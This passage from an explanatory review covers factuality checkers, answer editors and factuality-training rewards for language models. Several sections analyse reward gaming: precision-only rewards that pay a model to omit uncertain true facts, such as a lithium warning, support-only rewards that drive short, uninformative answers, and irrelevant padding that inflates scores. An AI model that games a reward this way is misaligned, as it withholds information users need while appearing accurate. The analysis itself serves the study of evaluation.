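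None of these studies gives a harm-weighted share across all five kinds of missed error. NOHARM measures severity, but only for recommended actions. FAVABench covers several types of false statement but does not measure their severity. Multiplying FAVABench's frequencies by NOHARM's severities would not give the share, because the two studies use different models, questions and units.

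## What happens when models are corrected or trained with these scores

Besides evaluation, developers use factuality scores to choose which sentences in a finished answer to correct, and to reward models during training for answers that score well. If a score misses an error, the error isn't flagged for correction and training doesn't penalize it.

### Editing a finished answer

Mishra and colleagues built an early editor, FAVA, in 2024. It takes an answer and five Wikipedia passages, then marks words to delete, inserts replacements and labels each error by type. To train it, they had ChatGPT and GPT-4 insert errors into about 35,000 correct passages, so the originals could serve as the corrections.

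The FAVA paper measured success by the change in FActScore on biographies. FAVA's edits raised ChatGPT's score from 66.7 to 70.0 per cent, and the scores of two weaker models by 4.4 and 9.3 points. But when ChatGPT edited its own biographies without any evidence, their score fell to 58.6 per cent.

A higher FActScore doesn't show which errors disappeared. In a separate detection test on answers from two models, FAVA's F1 scores were 54.5 and 57.3 per cent for entity errors but 25.0 and 34.5 per cent for relation errors. Since FAVA can only target errors it detects, it probably corrected a smaller share of relation errors than of entity errors.

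Carnerero-Cano, Pronesti and colleagues (2026), in *FACTCORRECTOR*, describe a newer editor that works in a loop:

1. It splits the answer into atomic facts and searches for evidence on each.
2. FactReasoner, the checker that calculates how likely each fact is to be true, labels a fact true if its probability is above 0.5, false if it is below, and unverified if it is exactly 0.5.
3. A language model receives the answer, the false and unverified facts and the related evidence, and rewrites the answer.
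4. FactReasoner scores the new version. If precision has gone up, the new version replaces the old one and the loop can start again. Otherwise the old version stays.

On 200 questions asking for simple explanations, this raised the precision of the answers from 0.78 to 0.97 with Llama-3.3-70B, and by about 0.2 with each of three other models. Llama reached 0.95 when it was simply asked to correct the answer from memory.

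These gains are hard to interpret because FactReasoner supplied the scores used to guide the rewriting, choose which versions to keep and evaluate the results. The corrector and the grader also used the same language model. Step 4 discards any version that scores lower, so the score is unlikely to fall whatever the quality of the edits. This may partly explain why FactCorrector's average score never fell on a set of history questions, where most rival editors lowered the scores.

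Results were less favourable in a small human study of 30 answers, which averaged 2.3 wrong and 4.4 correct facts. FactCorrector properly corrected 67.4 per cent of the wrong facts but failed to preserve 27.7 per cent of the correct ones, so it fixed about 1.6 errors and lost 1.2 correct facts per answer. Precision doesn't measure these losses. An automatic measure of coverage rose slightly on the 200 questions, so the rewrites may have added other relevant facts.

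The researchers also ran the editor on 100 true claims with partly misleading evidence. The editor should have left all of them alone. A judge found that between 60 and 87 per cent of the edited claims still meant the same as the originals, depending on the model.

Deleting claims can also raise a score without correcting the answer. If an editor removed the four unsupported facts from the Drug A answer, its score would rise from 56 to 100 per cent, but the reader would still not know about lithium. Reasoning errors are hard to edit because the fix may require a new argument. *Compartmentalised Agentic Reasoning for Clinical NLI* (2025) reports that small local revisions reliably corrected factual slips in clinical reasoning but rarely repaired a faulty structure. On questions about causes, the models revised few of their answers, but nearly all of those revisions were right.

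Prasad and colleagues combine editing with training. When their probe flags a claim, the model chooses whether to keep, retract or correct it. Other probes reward good retractions and corrections. The full system reduced hallucinations by 58 per cent. Only 10 of those 58 points came from the model making fewer errors, and another 13 came from the corrections themselves. The remaining 35 came from placing the corrections in the answer while the model was still writing, which apparently made the rest of the answer more accurate.

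### Training on preferences

The first methods trained models on pairs of answers. In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (2023), a program estimates how truthful each claim in two answers is, then averages the estimates for each answer. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) then makes the model more likely to write the answer with the higher average and less likely to write the other.

*FLAME* (2024) reports a conflict between training for factual accuracy and ordinary training to follow instructions, which encourages long, detailed answers. Training for either goal alone could harm the other, while training for both together improved both. *Mask-DPO* (2025) addresses the false sentences that can appear in a preferred answer and the true sentences that can appear in a rejected one. The model learns only from the correct sentences in the preferred answer and the incorrect ones in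 the rejected answer.

### What a precision-only reward pays for

Suppose a model could include four facts in an answer, and its chances of being right about them are 0.95, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.65. If it includes all four, its expected precision is their average, 0.85. If it leaves out the last one, the average of the other three is 0.917. In general, when a model drops a fact with probability p from an answer with n facts and an average probability of m, its expected precision changes by:

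(m − p) ÷ (n − 1)

This is positive whenever p is below m, so the reward favors dropping any fact to which the model assigns a below-average probability. The dropped fact was more likely true than false, and it could have been the lithium warning. The average is now 0.917, so the same process removes both facts at 0.90, leaving a single fact with an expected precision of 0.95.

*Learning to Reason for Factuality* sampled ten answers to each question and trained Llama-3.1-8B to imitate the most precise one. Average precision rose from 45.0 to 55.9 per cent, but the number of supported facts per answer fell from 23.5 to 17.5. More precise answers tended to be shorter, so for DPO the paper used only pairs of answers of similar length.

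### Adding detail and relevance

Later work mostly uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes new answers throughout training and becomes more likely to write ones like those that earned a high reward. The main reward in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* is:

R = F ÷ (T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μW

F is the number of supported claims, T is the total number of claims, and W is 1 if a language model rates the answer above one from the original model and 0 otherwise. The constants λ and μ are the weights for detail and relevance. An answer in the wrong format gets −1.

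The 1 in the first denominator prevents division by zero, but it also weakens the incentive to drop facts. With the four facts above, the first term is 3.4 ÷ 5, or 0.68. Dropping the least certain fact raises it to 2.75 ÷ 4, or 0.69, but dropping another lowers it to 1.85 ÷ 3, or 0.62. So the model still gains by leaving out the doubtful fact, but not by cutting the answer down to one fact.

The table shows averages over six sets of questions. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's, so 50 per cent means no difference.

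| Terms in the reward | Precision | Supported facts per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

The detail term produced more supported facts, but the judge favored the answers less because many of the facts had little to do with the question. In an early experiment, when asked who Leon Wildes was, a model replied that he was an immigration attorney, then listed correct facts about immigration law. The relevance term largely solved this but lowered precision by one or two points. No human raters checked these results.

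In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) use a simpler reward. A verifier compares the whole answer with retrieved documents and gives it 1 if it finds no contradiction and 0 otherwise. Because the answer isn't split into separate claims, the verifier might detect a false causal link that splitting would lose. But an invented cause doesn't lower the reward if no retrieved document contradicts it.

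On its own, this reward gives the model an even stronger incentive to say nothing than precision does. If the four facts above are independent and the verifier catches every error, an answer with all four has about a 50 per cent chance of earning the reward. Dropping the least certain fact raises the chance to 77 per cent, and an answer that states nothing always earns it. To counter this, the training includes a penalty for moving away from the original model. When this penalty was too weak, the model learned to write short, uninformative answers.

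With a suitable penalty, training reduced the number of claims in Qwen3-8B's biographies from 30.0 to 13.6, mostly by removing false or unsupported ones. The number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. The model's win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, fell slightly from 54.7 to 53.9 per cent, whereas training on VeriScore reduced it to 42.2 per cent.

### Rewarding the right content

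A checklist for each question can show whether an answer contains the right facts, not just enough of them. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, had language models write lists of required and optional points. An answer's coverage score is 0.8 times the share of required points it covers. Once it covers them all, optional points can add up to 0.2. The best-balanced reward was:

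R = 0.5G + 0.4C + 0.1W

G is 1 if every sentence has support and 0 otherwise, C is the coverage score, and W is again 1 if a judge prefers the answer to the original model's.

| Terms in the reward | Qwen3-4B: fully supported answers | Qwen3-4B: coverage | DeepSeek 8B: fully supported answers | DeepSeek 8B: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 21.4% | 0.46 | 20.6% | 0.36 |
| Support | 41.2% | 0.33 | 51.2% | 0.16 |
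| Support, detail and relevance | 30.8% | 0.42 | 49.6% | 0.22 |
| Checklist | 9.7% | 0.55 | 14.9% | 0.53 |
| Support, checklist and relevance | 27.3% | 0.50 | 38.2% | 0.46 |

These results are the most direct evidence that training against unsupported claims can increase omissions. Rewarding support alone more than doubled the DeepSeek model's share of fully supported answers but cut its coverage by more than half. General rewards for detail and relevance recovered only part of the lost coverage. The combined reward improved both measures for both models, although the same process produced the checklists for training and testing.

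Other rewards extend the same idea. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds a recall term based on facts the original model could state correctly, so the reward may not help with facts the model never knew. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) subtracts a penalty related to information density from the claim score. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) rewards a correct final answer plus the share of reasoning sentences that evidence supports. This reward does not test whether one sentence follows from another, so the flawed argument about Disease X could still earn credit for its true premises. *Thomson* (2026) comes closer to testing this with a reward for research reports that also checks claims against one another and links each claim to the claims that support it.

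### An independent comparison

Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, tried to reproduce five training methods, including FLAME and the reward from *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, but could not fully reproduce any of them. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B with each method and compared the results on the same tests. No method substantially improved on the original model.

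The model trained with the FAITH method had the highest precision on biographies, at 37.4 per cent compared with 35.1 per cent for the untrained model. But its answers were about a sentence long and averaged only 0.4 supported claims, down from 12.0 before training.

True claims that did not address the question appeared in roughly two-fifths of the biographies from the other four methods, and the reward from *Learning to Reason for Factuality* was higher when there were more of them. Removing these claims from the count lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and 11 to 15 points on general questions. The untrained model's precision fell by about as much, so the training probably did not cause most of this padding.

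These disappointing results do not prove that the methods fail, because Amatya and colleagues trained each method only once, on a small model and with less computation than the original researchers used. They ran the *Learning to Reason for Factuality* method for a tenth of the original training steps. The choice of evidence also mattered more than the choice of method, since checking biographies against Wikipedia instead of web search lowered precision by about 20 points.

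### Which errors change?

None of these results separates wrong relations, false causes, lost qualifiers and flawed reasoning from other errors, so they don't measure how training on atomic-fact or retrieval-based scores affects any of the four. Precision could rise because a model makes fewer causal mistakes, or because it stops explaining causes and lists dates instead.

The closest evidence comes from summarisation. Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026), in *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*, trained four models on pairs of similar summaries. They kept a pair only if two metrics scored the same summary higher. One metric compared the summary's meaning with the source's, and the other tested whether the source implied the summary.

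ChatGPT then sorted the errors in summaries written before and after training by type. Errors in nouns, predicates and quantifiers mostly became less common, which suggests that training can reduce some relation and scope errors as well as entity errors. But the metrics did not score atomic facts, and the categories did not include false causes or flawed reasoning. The summaries also became more abstract and left out details, so some errors may have disappeared because the statements containing them were dropped.

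An older study, *FRSUM* (2022), suggests that the training target matters. It describes training aimed at names and numbers in summaries. Human annotators found 10.6 per cent fewer errors on one dataset and 41.7 per cent fewer on another. Entity and circumstance errors, which the training targeted, fell substantially.

The nearest comparison for reasoning is training on physics problems without a factuality score. In *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026), reinforcement learning reduced the number of wrong attempts from 1,378 to 480. Misremembered facts became less common among the remaining wrong attempts, while logical and mathematical errors stayed about as common. The total number of logical errors still fell because there were far fewer wrong attempts.

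## What a check with wider coverage needs

A checker's overall score doesn't show which kinds of error it misses. To find out, testers can take texts they know to be sound and plant one error at a time: a wrong entity, a wrong relation, a false cause or order, a lost qualifier, an invalid reasoning step or a missing warning. They record how many errors of each kind the checker flags and how often it flags the originals.

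The kinds also need weights for harm. If errors of kind k cause a share sₖ of all the harm, and the checker catches a share rₖ of them, then:

harm-weighted recall = Σₖ sₖrₖ

Suppose entity errors cause 30 per cent of the harm and a checker catches 80 per cent of them, but only 10 per cent of everything else:

0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.10 = 0.31

The checker catches 31 per cent of the harm. Catching every entity error would raise this to only 37 per cent, while raising its recall on other errors from 10 to 30 per cent would bring it to 45 per cent. These shares are invented, and the formula assumes the checker is as likely to catch a dangerous error as a mild one of the same kind.

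Doctors can supply harm ratings, as they did for NOHARM, but this is slow. In *No-Harm-Jury*, Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa (2026) tried to automate this for medical answers. Five language models rate each answer from 0 to 1 on seven kinds of harm, such as false information and loss of privacy, which takes 35 calls per answer. The system uses the median of the five ratings for each kind. The models disagreed widely, with Gemma 3 27B rating social harm at about twice the panel's average. One of the five models had also written the answers. Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa chose the weights for the seven kinds themselves and recommend a formal study with clinicians and ethicists to test them. The ratings apply to whole answers, so a tester would have to rate each text with and without the planted error to estimate the harm it adds.

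### When the key fact is wrong or missing

*All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues, 2025) introduces VITALERRORS, a dataset of answers whose most important information is missing or false. GPT-4o answered 6,733 questions in a paragraph each, then wrote two altered versions of each answer, one that left out the most important information and one that falsified it. For a question about which tribe Geronimo belonged to, the first version drops the sentence that names the tribe, and the second changes "Apache" to "Sioux".

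The same researchers propose a set of measures called VITAL. GPT-4o ranks the claims in an answer by their importance to the question and labels some of them vital. Vital precision is the share of the vital claims that evidence supports. For vital recall, GPT-4o lists facts from source documents, and the score is the share of the vital facts that the answer covers.

These are the results for questions with a single correct answer:

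| Measure | Original answer | Key fact missing | Key fact false |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 82.6% | 82.8% | 76.6% |
| Vital precision | 72.8% | 72.2% | 48.7% |
| Ordinary recall | 27.7% | 19.1% | 23.5% |
| Vital recall | 52.4% | 27.5% | 36.7% |
| Answers with an unsupported vital claim | 45.0% | 42.2% | 89.5% |
| Answers that lack a vital fact | 54.3% | 68.1% | 68.5% |

FActScore fell by only 6 points when the key fact was false and didn't fall when it was missing. Vital precision fell by 24 points when the key fact was false, mainly because it divides by fewer claims. The original answers had 22.4 claims on average, of which 4.3 were vital, so one false vital claim should lower FActScore by about 4 points and vital precision by about 23. Vital precision has a smaller advantage on open-ended requests such as biographies, where 11 of 29 claims were vital. There, a false key fact lowered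 FActScore by 5 points and vital precision by 7.

The last two rows of the table show how often each measure would go off if it were used as an alarm. An alarm for any unsupported vital claim would go off for 90 per cent of the falsified answers, but also for 45 per cent of the originals. Some originals contain real errors, so not all of those alarms are false, but a user would still have to look into nearly half of ordinary answers. The alarm for missing facts is much weaker, since it would go off for 68 per cent of the answers that lacked the key fact and 54 per cent of the originals.

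Even the fall in recall is partly due to length, because removing the key information shortened answers by 5.5 claims on average. Like importance-weighted recall, VITAL ranks facts by their importance to the question, not by danger.

### Nine kinds of error in peer reviews

*HalluPeer* (Lin, Yao and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of planted errors, in reviews of machine-learning papers. Reviews are a demanding test because a checker must compare each claim with a long technical paper and distinguish false claims about the paper from harsh but fair criticism. The benchmark includes 12,000 papers and about 38,000 reviews. A language model plants the errors, and a further check discards any altered sentence that still means the same as the original.

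The table lists the nine error types, with F1 scores for classifying the error in a sentence already identified as false. The last column gives the scores of a model that Lin and colleagues fine-tuned on errors they had planted.

| Type | What is wrong | GPT-5.2 | Fine-tuned Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | A figure | 0.66 | 0.91 |
| Reasoning error | The conclusion drawn from correct information | 0.38 | 0.87 |
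| Entity | A name or noun phrase | 0.34 | 0.83 |
| Temporal | Tense, time or degree of certainty | 0.31 | 0.87 |
| Overgeneralisation | The breadth of the claim | 0.23 | 0.79 |
| Attribution failure | The source, or the lack of one | 0.19 | 0.64 |
| Context-based meaning | The reading of an ambiguous word or idiom | 0.19 | 0.82 |
| Hyperbole | The strength of the claim | 0.15 | 0.87 |
| False concatenation | Details of different things run together | 0.12 | 0.82 |

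Lin and colleagues take such results as evidence that models detect surface errors better than deeper ones. But a model could notice that a sentence is false and still label it an overgeneralisation when the label in the answer key is hyperbole. The detection results cover nine error types, not including omission, and pool them all, so they don't provide the separate recall figures that harm-weighted recall needs.

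GPT-5.2 detected 89 per cent of the reviews with planted errors, but its precision was 55 per cent and its overall accuracy only 58 per cent, which implies that it also flagged nearly three-quarters of the unaltered reviews. Its accuracy was 80 per cent when it judged single sentences. Four specialised checkers built by other researchers for other kinds of text did barely better than guessing on whole reviews. The fine-tuned model reached an accuracy of 90 per cent on reviews and 94 per cent on sentences.

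The fine-tuned model's lead looks different on real errors. Two experts read 1,161 genuine reviews and found 20 hallucinations:

| Checker | Real errors caught, out of 20 | Sound reviews flagged, out of 1,141 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17 | 3 |
| Qwen3-32B, prompted | 19 | 337 |
| Qwen3-32B, fine-tuned | 20 | 252 |

Compared with Opus, the fine-tuned model caught three more errors and raised 249 more false alarms, or 83 for each extra error caught. By these figures, it is the better choice only if missing an error is at least 83 times as bad as looking into a false alarm. With just 20 errors, the difference of three could easily be chance, unlike the difference in false alarms.

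The planted errors also made the fine-tuned model look more precise than it was. Judging by its scores, it flagged about 13 per cent of sound reviews in the closest test with planted errors, compared with 22 per cent of genuine reviews. One reason is that reviewers sometimes repeat an exaggerated claim from the paper, and the model treats the exaggeration as the reviewer's. When the researchers inspected 200 of its alarms on a larger set of genuine reviews, only 11 were real hallucinations. A coverage test with planted errors therefore needs a follow-up test on natural text.

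### When only the wording changes

A coverage test should also include changes that preserve meaning, since a checker that reacts to new wording will raise false alarms. Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025), in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, had GPT-4o reword summaries of science fiction stories, legal judgments and computer science papers in seven ways meant to preserve their meaning. They scored the original and reworded summaries with six automatic metrics. For each sentence in a summary, their program finds the most similar passages in the source, scores the sentence against each one and keeps the highest score.

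These are average scores for the legal summaries, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Metric | Original | Paraphrased | Shortened | Source sentence added | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.38 |
| SummaC-ZS | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.22 |
| UniEval | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.39 |
| MiniCheck | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.40 |

A developer who set AlignScore's threshold at 0.45 would accept the average original summary and reject the average paraphrase. Copying an unrelated sentence from the source into the summary raised three of the four scores. AlignScore's average for the original legal summaries also rose from 0.36 to 0.64 when the program retrieved passages of five sentences instead of one, so a threshold that suits one set-up may not suit another.

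The last column is harder to interpret. The negated versions were supposed to use double negatives, such as "not inexpensive" for "expensive", and Mujahid and colleagues treat the large drops in score as failures by the metrics. But a separate model classified 56 per cent of the sentences in the negated legal summaries as contradicting the originals, compared with at most 3 per cent for any other rewording. The researchers reply that a sentence can look contradictory by itself even when the whole summary keeps its meaning. Their published example undermines this reply, because the original sentence says that certain models learn from observations and the negated version says that they do not. That sentence deserves a low score, so some of the apparent failures are probably correct results. Testers need to check that supposedly harmless changes preserve the meaning, just as they check that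 planted errors are errors.

### Modelling support and contradiction

A check can cover more errors if it compares each claim with more evidence. In FactReasoner, Marinescu and colleagues give each retrieved passage a starting probability of 0.99 and each claim 0.5. A language model then reads each pair of texts and estimates the probability that one supports or contradicts the other. These estimates become factors, and the probability of any combination of true and false statements is proportional to the product of its factors.

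The 0.32 in the earlier example comes from one passage that supports the claim with a probability of 0.8 and another that contradicts it with a probability of 0.9. If both passages are true, the two products are:

- claim true: 0.5 × 0.8 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.04
- claim false: 0.5 × (1 − 0.8) × 0.9 = 0.09

The probability of the claim is 0.04 ÷ (0.04 + 0.09), or 0.31. Allowing for the 1 per cent chance that each passage is wrong raises it to 0.32.

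Marinescu and colleagues tested three versions on 157 biographies in which people had labelled the facts. These are the results with Llama-3.1-70B. F1 measures how well each method identified the supported facts, and the error is the average gap between a biography's estimated and true precision.

| Method | Wikipedia: F1 | Wikipedia: error | Google: F1 | Google: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 0.73 | 0.16 | 0.82 | 0.14 |
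| FactReasoner, each claim with its own passages | 0.71 | 0.23 | 0.81 | 0.11 |
| FactReasoner, each claim with all passages | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.83 | 0.16 |
| FactReasoner, with links between passages too | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.83 | 0.16 |

The gain with Wikipedia came from comparing every claim with every passage, because a passage retrieved for one claim often settled another. The second row shows that the probabilities alone didn't help. Adding links between passages made no difference, since most passages agreed. A fair test of how the system handles conflict would need sources that disagree. With Google results, which contain more relevant text but also more noise, the advantage in F1 nearly disappeared. On questions without human labels, Marinescu and colleagues describe the system's performance as comparable to its competitors'.

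The extra comparisons take a lot of computation. If 31 claims retrieved 60 different passages, an ordinary checker would need about 31 verdicts. Comparing every claim with every passage would take 1,860, and comparing the passages with one another could add 3,540. Performance also depends on the model that judges the pairs. With a much smaller model, F1 on Wikipedia evidence fell from 0.83 to 0.53.

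### Describing a complete answer

FactReasoner still starts from the claims in the answer, so it can't detect a missing warning. GAMUT, a benchmark that Meta published in August 2026, starts from a description of a good answer. In *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation*, this description can contain five kinds of item:

- a single fact
- a list in which every item is necessary, such as the main ingredients of a dish
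- a list from which the answer needs only enough items, such as dishes that use an ingredient
- a process whose steps have an order
- a relationship between things, such as how one option compares with another

Each item is labeled critical, valuable or background. Fixed rules then turn the description into short checks that a language model can judge one by one. For example, a process becomes one check for each step and another for their order. A list of seven acceptable dishes might become a critical check that the answer names at least two, plus a less important check for each dish.

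The judge decides whether the answer meets each check (M is the number it meets), partly meets it (P), leaves it out (S) or contradicts it (C). The score for each level of importance is:

(M + 0.5P − 2C) ÷ (M + P + S + 2C)

Suppose an answer about Drug A is given four critical checks and passes three. If it leaves out the lithium warning, it scores 3 ÷ 4, or 0.75. If it says that the combination is safe, it scores (3 − 2) ÷ (3 + 2), or 0.20. The final score weights the critical level at 0.6, the valuable level at 0.3 and the background at 0.1.

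The benchmark has 1,813 questions about everyday photographs, most of them taken with smart glasses. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest of 14 models, at 58.7 out of 100. It left out 29 per cent of the required content and contradicted 4 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 left out 39 per cent and contradicted 3 per cent. Gemini scored 73.7 when the question named the object in the photograph, so some of its omissions came from failing to recognise the object.

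Almost every question needed structure, as only 2 per cent of the descriptions consisted entirely of single facts. A process appeared in 17 per cent of them, but an explicit relationship appeared in only 6 per cent, so GAMUT offers little evidence about relation errors. It also can't replace a check of the claims an answer makes, because a false claim doesn't lower the score unless it contradicts one of the checks.

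Its scores changed little when Claude Opus 4.8 replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge. The 14 models stayed in the same order, and no score changed by more than 1.8 points. This is good evidence that Gemini didn't favour its own answers when judging. But Gemini also drafted the questions and descriptions, so the facts that count as necessary may still favour it, even after people revised them.

Most of the work comes before anyone checks an answer. Gemini researched each question on the web and drafted the description, and a small in-house team revised the drafts in two rounds. Ordinary annotators could not improve on Gemini's drafts. Once the description exists, checking an answer takes about 15 simple verdicts and no new search. This method suits a benchmark or a hospital's standard discharge summary, but not a chatbot that must answer questions nobody has prepared for.

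### One strong model or several checks?

A developer who wants wider coverage could combine specialised tools: DoveScore for the order of events, TriQua for qualifiers, a step checker for reasoning and a GAMUT-style list for omissions. Each would catch errors that the others miss, but their false alarms would also add up. If five checks each wrongly flag 5 per cent of sound texts, and do so independently, together they flag:

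1 − 0.95⁵ = 0.23

So nearly a quarter of sound texts would get at least one false alarm. The alternative is to give a strong model the whole text and the source, and ask it to look for every kind of error.

The best recent evidence on accuracy comes from the peer reviews, where the strong model did better. Opus 4.7 caught most of the real errors with hardly any false alarms, although Anthropic has released stronger models since. But the test covered one kind of text with 20 errors, and it compared Opus 4.7 with a single fine-tuned model, not a set of tools for different kinds of error. A strong model also doesn't always do better when it checks the whole text at once. GPT-5.4 mini raised fewer false alarms on mathematical proofs when it checked them module by module, and GPT-5.2 was far more accurate on single sentences of a review than on whole reviews.

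Specialised training has a clearer advantage in locating errors, which matters because an editor or reader needs to know where the problem is. Lin and colleagues asked models to mark the false words in a review. GPT-5.2 had an F1 of 0.58 when any overlap with the planted error counted and 0.46 when the marks had to match exactly. The fine-tuned Qwen model scored 0.90 and 0.86. Its lead may be smaller on natural errors, which often have no exact boundaries.

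The strong model is simpler to run because it can read a text once, while a claim-by-claim checker makes dozens of calls. A smaller model can reduce the work further by choosing which texts the strong model reads. On the genuine reviews, the fine-tuned model would have sent Opus only 272 of the 1,161, less than a quarter. This would not by itself catch more errors, because Opus would presumably still miss the same three. To find all 20 errors, a person would have to read all 272 reviews, or about 14 for each real error.
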